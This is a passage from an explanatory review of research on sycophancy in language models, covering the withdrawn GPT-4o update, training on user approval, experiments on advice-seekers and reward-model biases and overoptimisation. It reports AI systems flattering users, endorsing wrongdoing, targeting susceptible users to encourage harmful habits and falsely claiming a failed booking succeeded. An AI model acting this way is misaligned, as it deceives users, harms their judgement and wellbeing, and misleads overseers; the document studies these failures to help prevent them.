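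Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty and describe this part of their work as theoretical. The closest test is an earlier paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which used a small classifier to find signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and subtracted the classifier's output from the reward. This reduced sycophancy in several open models. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the other benefits of preference training than a cruder one does.

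### Whether AI feedback avoids the problem

Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results support replacing human choices with explicit rules or oversight by models. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, goes further and argues that sycophancy is a structural flaw of learning what people prefer. Cheng recommends training models mainly on what is wrong with an answer, because errors are easier to define and check. Cheng reports no new experiments, and the theorem doesn't support such a general conclusion. The same mechanism reduces sycophancy wherever annotators favour corrections, as the public reward models did on most prompts.

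Written rules don't reliably remove the bias either. For *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma model choose between answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model to those choices, with a separate weight for each behaviour, and sycophancy received a positive weight. The paper proposes forbidding positive weights on sycophancy, which developers can do if they can see the weights. But it also notes that even with a large penalty on sycophancy, the reward model can still favour the more sycophantic answer if the grader wrongly gives that answer a lower sycophancy score.

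Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the criteria used to grade a model's answers could themselves encourage sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, using criteria that emphasised either one of 20 values or its opposite.

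After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to emphasise the opposite value. The difference grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at step 1,000. This is direct evidence of amplification during training, but the effect is small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values likely to cause it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

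### People who label answers to their own prompts

Developers could also change who does the labelling. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because it feels kinder to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, bias should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, but they don't test this.

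The effect could be large. Suppose 20% of people hold a misconception and choose the answer that agrees with it 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time. If randomly chosen annotators label the answers, the agreeing answer wins 42% of comparisons, and its reward is 0.3 lower than the other answer's. If people instead label answers to their own prompts, every annotator on prompts that express the misconception holds it, so the agreeing answer wins 90% of comparisons and its reward is 2.2 higher.

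Evidence from existing datasets is suggestive at best. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic-HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. When users made mistaken claims about morality or other people, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic-HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

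Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so the conjecture would explain why they were the most forgiving of these mistakes. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, their models and the instructions people received. A proper test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and people who didn't label the same answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, since it tends to be strongest where the user is right. This weakens the claim that annotators simply like flattery. But the researchers did not train a model on these choices, and their results don't show that the effect on a trained model would be small. If answers that agree with mistaken users won 52% of mixed comparisons, all by the same narrow margin, training at β = 10 would raise agreement from 30% to 49%.

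Independent labelling has limits too. The crowdworkers in the misconception test had not written the prompts, yet they sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer. Independent labellers also know less about what the user needed, which Yeh and colleagues found to be one reason annotators disagree. In a chatbot, each thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so the conjecture would also apply to user feedback. This kind of feedback was at issue when OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

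### How much sycophancy is there before preference training

The theory describes a change from a starting point, which two studies from late 2026 measured. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses just before and just after preference training.

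| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were for OLMo 3. That model's largest increase came later, when its agreement with opinions rose by another 11.7 points during training on verifiable rewards, which involved no annotator preferences. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They point instead to the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

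These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows changes in either direction, but they count against treating preference training as the usual source of the problem. They don't rule out human preferences as a cause, because other language models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so the open models may have copied its effects.

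Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answer when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After further training, every model changed its answer more often in response to this objection. This tendency had already increased after the models were trained to imitate example answers. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

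This study also complicates the idea that a confident base model is safe. Yao and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured its own answer before the user said anything. When the user then named a wrong alternative, OLMo 2 switched to it on every question in the fifth where it had been most confident, at every training stage after the base model. Confidence beforehand is not enough, because the protection in the theorem comes from rarely agreeing after the user has spoken.

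The proposed penalty only keeps agreement from rising, so a high starting point also limits what it can achieve. On the first test in the table, a penalty that worked perfectly would have left OLMo 3's agreement rate at 60.5% instead of 63.8%. To lower the rate further, the developer would need a larger penalty or different example answers.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Larger commercial models vary widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. When the models had no user profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, and some of the Claude models were close to zero.

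The models agreed most with users who seemed least willing to hear a correction. Inappropriate agreement averaged 34% when the user sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, and 14% when the user invited criticism. The preference data also favored agreeable answers more strongly when users were less open to disagreement.

A near-zero rate doesn't prove good judgement, though. The test messages contain false, disputed or unverifiable claims but no plainly correct ones, so a model that contradicted everyone would also do well.

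## What happens when users' approval becomes the training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users. Part of its training had rewarded answers that users liked. User feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, costs the developer almost nothing and comes from the people the product is meant to serve. But in later experiments, people preferred flattering answers even when those answers clouded their judgement, and still preferred them after three weeks.

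### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of its two accounts, that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of the flattery was merely silly. When a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current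 and former employees.

OpenAI's training procedure resembled the one it had used for InstructGPT, but the reward now combined several signals with different weights. These measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users liked it. Engineers often tested small training changes separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated it for release.

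The April update changed ChatGPT's memory, its use of user feedback and the freshness of its data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings were not entirely new to the process, since OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions them as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test the new model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. No test in the launch review specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. The safety tests mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might cause. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but a model can pass them and still praise a bad business plan.

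OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how people used the product. The results were good, but they were weak evidence of quality because a model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them. This part of the test mainly showed that the training had worked, and it could not reveal a fault that users reward.

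The remaining check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talked to the model, and some felt it was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that these testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

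OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) saw the vibe checks as more evidence that the AI industry relies on "vibes", though in this case the checks were more accurate than the measurements.

### How much is known about the cause

OpenAI first said, without qualification, that the model had become overly supportive because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Later that week, it was more careful about naming a cause.

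| Statement in the second account | How OpenAI presented it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on users' ratings | Fact |
| The launch review had no specific test for sycophancy | Fact |
| Several changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together | "Early assessment" |
| Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | Belief |
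| User feedback amplified the shift | Likely |
| ChatGPT's memory of its users made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without the new signal to establish its effect, and neither account reports such a comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their diagnosis fits the formal account of amplification in the previous section, but they made it after the event.

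*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published by Meta, compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the company's chatbot. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to "love reactions", the heart emojis that users can attach to an answer. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. A reward model was trained on a million examples to predict love reactions. Each version of the chatbot model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

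| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one answer in 1,000 receives a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model's tone became more cheerful, but it scored 16% lower on a helpfulness measure learned from annotators' choices, and its safety score also fell.

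People often use a heart to end a conversation, and the model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. OpenAI's tone team thought HH had the opposite fault of being too eager to keep people talking. The fault therefore depends partly on which sign of approval the developer rewards. Han and colleagues' test shows that weight on approval can reduce helpfulness, but they didn't measure sycophancy, so it doesn't show that this weight makes a model agree with mistaken users.

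### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its review process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates.

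OpenAI went back to a model from late March, but this didn't remove the problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them.

Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and using the scores as a reward signal. This resembles the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues later analysed. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

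These reductions are large, but they are measured against a later GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. They also cover only the sycophancy that OpenAI's graders recognise. If the graders used in training and testing miss the same kinds of sycophancy, a model could learn subtler flattery without scoring worse.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that 65–80% fewer answers fell short of the company's standards in conversations with people in distress. OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

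Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Their investigation also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; three of them died. HH was available for only a few days, and troubling conversations had begun before its release, so it would be wrong to attribute these cases to the April reward signal.

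### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested what could happen if a developer trained a model on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with prior safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the answers with especially high or low ratings.

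| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations resembling therapy | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Travel booking | News that the booking had worked | Claim success after an error |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant short-term experience if the user went ahead | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

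The original model behaved well in most of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the booking example, a false answer earned a better rating than a true one mainly because the simulated user couldn't see that the booking had failed, rather than because it flattered the user.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice and only a small share rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to identify the susceptible users and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

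Training on users' approval rewards a model for telling users apart and giving each group what it approves of. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that treats everyone alike can please at most 98% of users, but a model that can tell the groups apart can please them all. This behavior is hard to see in an average, because 98% of the model's answers would still be appropriate.

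Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to exploit than paid annotators' ratings, because a user's own messages reveal a good deal about the person who will judge the answer. Annotators usually rate answers to other people's messages, so a model can't adapt its answers to them. The researchers also tried several safeguards, which gave only partial protection.

The experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people. The researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, and they described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target such users when it was not told that they were gullible, but real people may be much harder to identify from an ordinary message. The researchers acknowledge that the setting about trying something harmful is unrealistic. Most importantly, conversations lasted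 only one or two turns, so the simulated users had little chance to discover that the advice was bad. The researchers argue that the problem would arise even if only a few real users gave ratings like those of the simulated users.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed value judgements or personal decisions to the model. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the ratings may reflect other features of the conversations. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

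They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, risky answers became neither much more nor much less common. Users seemed to prefer risky answers, but the reward model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

### How often models take the user's side

The clearest evidence about real people comes from experiments on personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The journal version, published in *Science* in 2026, adds a third experiment and brings the total to 2,405 participants.

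Before the experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They compared this with people's views, mostly from the discussion site Reddit. In one case, reprinted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top commenter on Reddit explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

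In the paper's headline result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did (50% in the 2025 version). It is unclear whether this difference is in percent or percentage points. For general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The labels in the paper's chart suggest that this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at 87%. If it means 48% of 39%, the models' rate was only 58%. Either way, the rate covers only answers that clearly took a side, which the typical model did in about 885 of 3,027 answers.

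The other two tests are easier to interpret. One used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The human rate is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. The other test used 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible behaviour. The models endorsed 47% of the actions, again counting only answers that took a side.

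### Higher ratings for worse advice

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit voters had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had set up the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to question it.

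The table shows the estimated effect of the approving answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' response | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
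| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All 12 effects were statistically significant. In the conversations about real conflicts, the effects were a 25% increase in people's belief that they were right and a 10% fall in their willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

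A warning label would probably not help much. Participants trusted an answer less when the researchers said it came from an AI system, but the answer influenced their judgement just as strongly. A warmer or more machine-like tone didn't make a significant difference either.

These experiments separate whether people like an answer from whether it helps them, while a thumbs-up combines the two. Philosophers have objected that people can prefer what harms them. This becomes a practical problem here because training a model on the ratings in the third row of the table would push it towards the effects in the first two rows.

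The extent of the harm from those effects is less certain. Independent voters had found the participant to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants in those conflicts may therefore have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may have come from criticism making people more apologetic. All the participants lived in the United States, and the main measures were intentions reported immediately after reading the answer or finishing the chat.

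### Does approval fade with time

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, address two of these gaps. They compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, and their main experiment lasted three weeks. In that experiment, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems, which the researchers chose so that uncritical support could do harm.

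Participants consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one, which suggests that they did not come to see through its flattery. They also felt increasingly understood by it, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't feel better understood by other people or become more willing to accept that they might be wrong. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but this measure was exploratory, though preregistered. They didn't spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that approval can last without a matching benefit than that flattery does serious harm.

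### Would measuring longer-term satisfaction help

In its first account, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback. How well this would correct a focus on short-term approval depends on what the developer measures.

The easiest measure is whether people come back. HH would have passed this test, since users in the A/B test were more likely to return to it daily. Participants in all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also more willing to return to an adviser that had approved of their behaviour. Meta had chosen love reactions partly because they predicted retention. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A person may return because a chatbot is useful or because it is flattering, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish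 between these reasons.

A developer could instead ask users for a second rating some weeks later, but the three-week experiment suggests many would still prefer the sycophantic model. Letting people choose a chatbot's personality, which OpenAI also proposed, has the same weakness. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than those who chose another style to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

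Asking users later whether they regret an interaction would catch some failures, but only those the users have noticed by then. In the data from Claude, some users sent messages that the model wrote for them and then wished they hadn't. Conversations with signs of such actions received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs received more thumbs-up than average, presumably because most of these users still held the beliefs.

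The most informative measures concern people's lives outside the chat, such as how satisfied they are with their relationships. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the three-week experiment, which is few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But the developer would have to assign models at random and follow up with people who stop using the product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) shows how difficult such follow-up is. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and could reach only 439 about a year later, 108 of whom had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but without random assignment the study can't establish which caused the other.

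Outcomes like these are also poorly suited to training. If someone is less satisfied with their friends after 12 conversations, the survey doesn't show which answer was responsible, so the developer can't easily turn the result into a score for each answer. Han and colleagues warn that even retention can be much harder to predict than an immediate reaction. Long-term measures are more useful for deciding whether to release a finished model, provided the developer is willing to reject one that users like. The improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5 came from scoring sycophancy directly during training, which requires the developer to decide what counts as too much agreement instead of relying on users' ratings.

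## How reward models mistake surface features for quality

A reward model can mistake features such as flattery and length for quality, because a comparison records which answer people preferred but not why. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a reward model can fit the data partly by rewarding length, and a language model can then score higher by writing longer answers that are no better. This can happen even when every annotator agrees, whereas near-duplicate answers distort scores only when people disagree.

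*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for bias towards five surface features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The models often favoured answers with more of these features when people didn't. Extra training corrected the bias towards jargon and vagueness, but not towards the other three.

### Changing one feature at a time

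Long answers often contain more information, so a reward model that favours them may be right to. To separate surface features such as length from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because rewriting can change other things too. In one example, GPT-4o added jargon such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis" to a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and weight.

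Researchers made 100 pairs of responses for each feature and scored them with four open reward models. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority's choice served as the standard. The reward models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people chose it in 34%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 48% of pairs, while people chose it in 21%. The models chose the structured version about 90% of the time, but people chose it about as often.

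Overall, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness, and about 15% for structure. Picking the jargon version at random in 48% of pairs would have given a rate of about 49%, so the reward models' choices on jargon were no closer to people's than random ones.

Sycophancy here means agreeable wording, not agreement with false beliefs. The reward models chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

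The human votes are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so the 71.9% agreement on length means that only about one pair in six produced a unanimous vote. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous one time in four, or less often if they could also call a tie, as these participants could. The majority's verdict on a particular pair was therefore not much better than a guess, even though people's overall preference for shorter answers was too strong to be chance. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three judges there were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

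### Tracing the bias to the training data

On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with being chosen by the reward model and −0.12 with being chosen by people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of models' choices as of people's. The difference in sign matters more than this ratio, because the features helped an answer with the reward model and slightly hurt it with people. Both correlations are fairly weak, and even the larger one accounts for only 13% of the variation in choices. The averages also hide differences between features, such as people's liking for structure.

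All four reward models had learned from Skywork, a public collection of comparisons, so the researchers checked 2,500 of its examples for the same features. An answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when only it was structured, and 54.4% of the time when only it contained jargon.

Training can greatly amplify such small imbalances. If a reward model attributed them entirely to the features themselves, it would add 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 for jargon under the Bradley–Terry model. If the base model used each feature in half of its answers, training at an optimisation strength of β = 10 would raise that share to 99.8% for structure and 85% for jargon.

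The training data explain some of the biases better than others. For length and vagueness, the correlation with preference in the Skywork examples was about the same as in people's votes on the rewritten pairs, where people usually rejected the longer version. An imbalance in the Skywork examples is therefore unlikely to have caused the reward models' bias toward longer responses. The models may have learned it from other features that tend to accompany length, or at an earlier stage of training.

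### Corrective training data

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and left the preferred answer unchanged. In the new pairs for jargon, for example, a plain answer was preferred to one full of jargon. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and included some ordinary comparisons for two of the features, structure and jargon.

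Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the version with more of a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results for individual features were much less even:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
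|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The slight increases for sycophancy and structure may be noise, but the method gives a reason to expect them. GPT-4o added the feature to answers that had already lost their comparisons, so training on the new pairs leads a reward model to associate the feature with bad answers, when the aim is to make the feature irrelevant. This helps if the model overvalued the feature to begin with. The reward models' preference for structure already matched people's, so the extra training pushed it too low.

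The researchers didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so their results don't show whether its answers would have improved.

### SEAL and the limits of noisy labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured what a reward model learns from a particular dataset. It compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on the same three datasets, but only one was also trained on Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in Anthropic-HH for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features that training was supposed to teach, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a model might learn by accident.

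SEAL has three measures:

- Feature imprint is the number of points by which a feature raises the reward when the other labelled features stay the same.
- Alignment resistance is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher than the preferred one.
- Alignment robustness is how well the reward model's agreement with annotators survives when the answers change in style but keep their meaning.

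The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 for the model trained without Anthropic-HH and 2.09 for the model trained with it, on scales that run from roughly −8 to 7. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore taught the intended values and reduced the reward for eloquence but didn't remove it. These imprints come from a regression on existing texts, so a feature that GPT-4 Turbo didn't label could explain part of an effect. The rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provide better evidence of cause and effect.

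The reward model trained on Anthropic-HH favoured the rejected answer in 26% of comparisons, a rate called alignment resistance. The other reward model also favoured the rejected answer in 18% of comparisons, but not in the remaining 8%. Revel and colleagues call these failures of training, but noisy labels could account for most of them. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic-HH (see the earlier section on minority preferences), so even a reward model that always sided with the majority of possible annotators would contradict at least a quarter of the recorded choices.

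Other results from SEAL support this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the comparisons that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favored neither answer. Revel and colleagues think unclear comparisons cause much of the resistance.

In a robustness test, another language model rewrote 1% of the answer pairs, and the reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by 13% when rewriting made the preferred answer sound less positive, and by 12% when it made the rejected answer sound more positive. These effects are small, but a language model would have many opportunities to exploit them during training.

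### When a higher score means a worse answer

If training keeps pushing a language model towards high scores, the reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is hard to measure using human raters, because researchers would need fresh ratings at many points during training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. When they optimised a language model against each smaller model, the gold model's scores for its answers rose at first and then fell.

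Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model's score is set to zero. The constant a determines how fast quality improves at first, and b determines how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not optimisation strength.) With best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving b would double both the distance to the peak and the gain in quality there.

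The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and training on more comparisons also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not change the gold score at a given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

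For quality to decline as scores rise, the reward model's errors must get worse among the answers that training favours. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond what helps. Random error alone can't explain the decline. If a score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, selecting for high scores would still raise quality by half a point for every point of score.

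The gold-model experiment couldn't measure any difference between what people choose and what is good for them, because it treated the gold model's scores as true quality. If the gold model had scored jargon highly, adding jargon would have counted as an improvement.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality also rises and then falls as optimization continues with DPO and similar methods, even after correcting for length. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward model doesn't always cause this pattern. For example, an error that raises every score equally does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy matters most among the very best answers.

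*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new comparisons reduced overoptimisation in simulations with a gold reward model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

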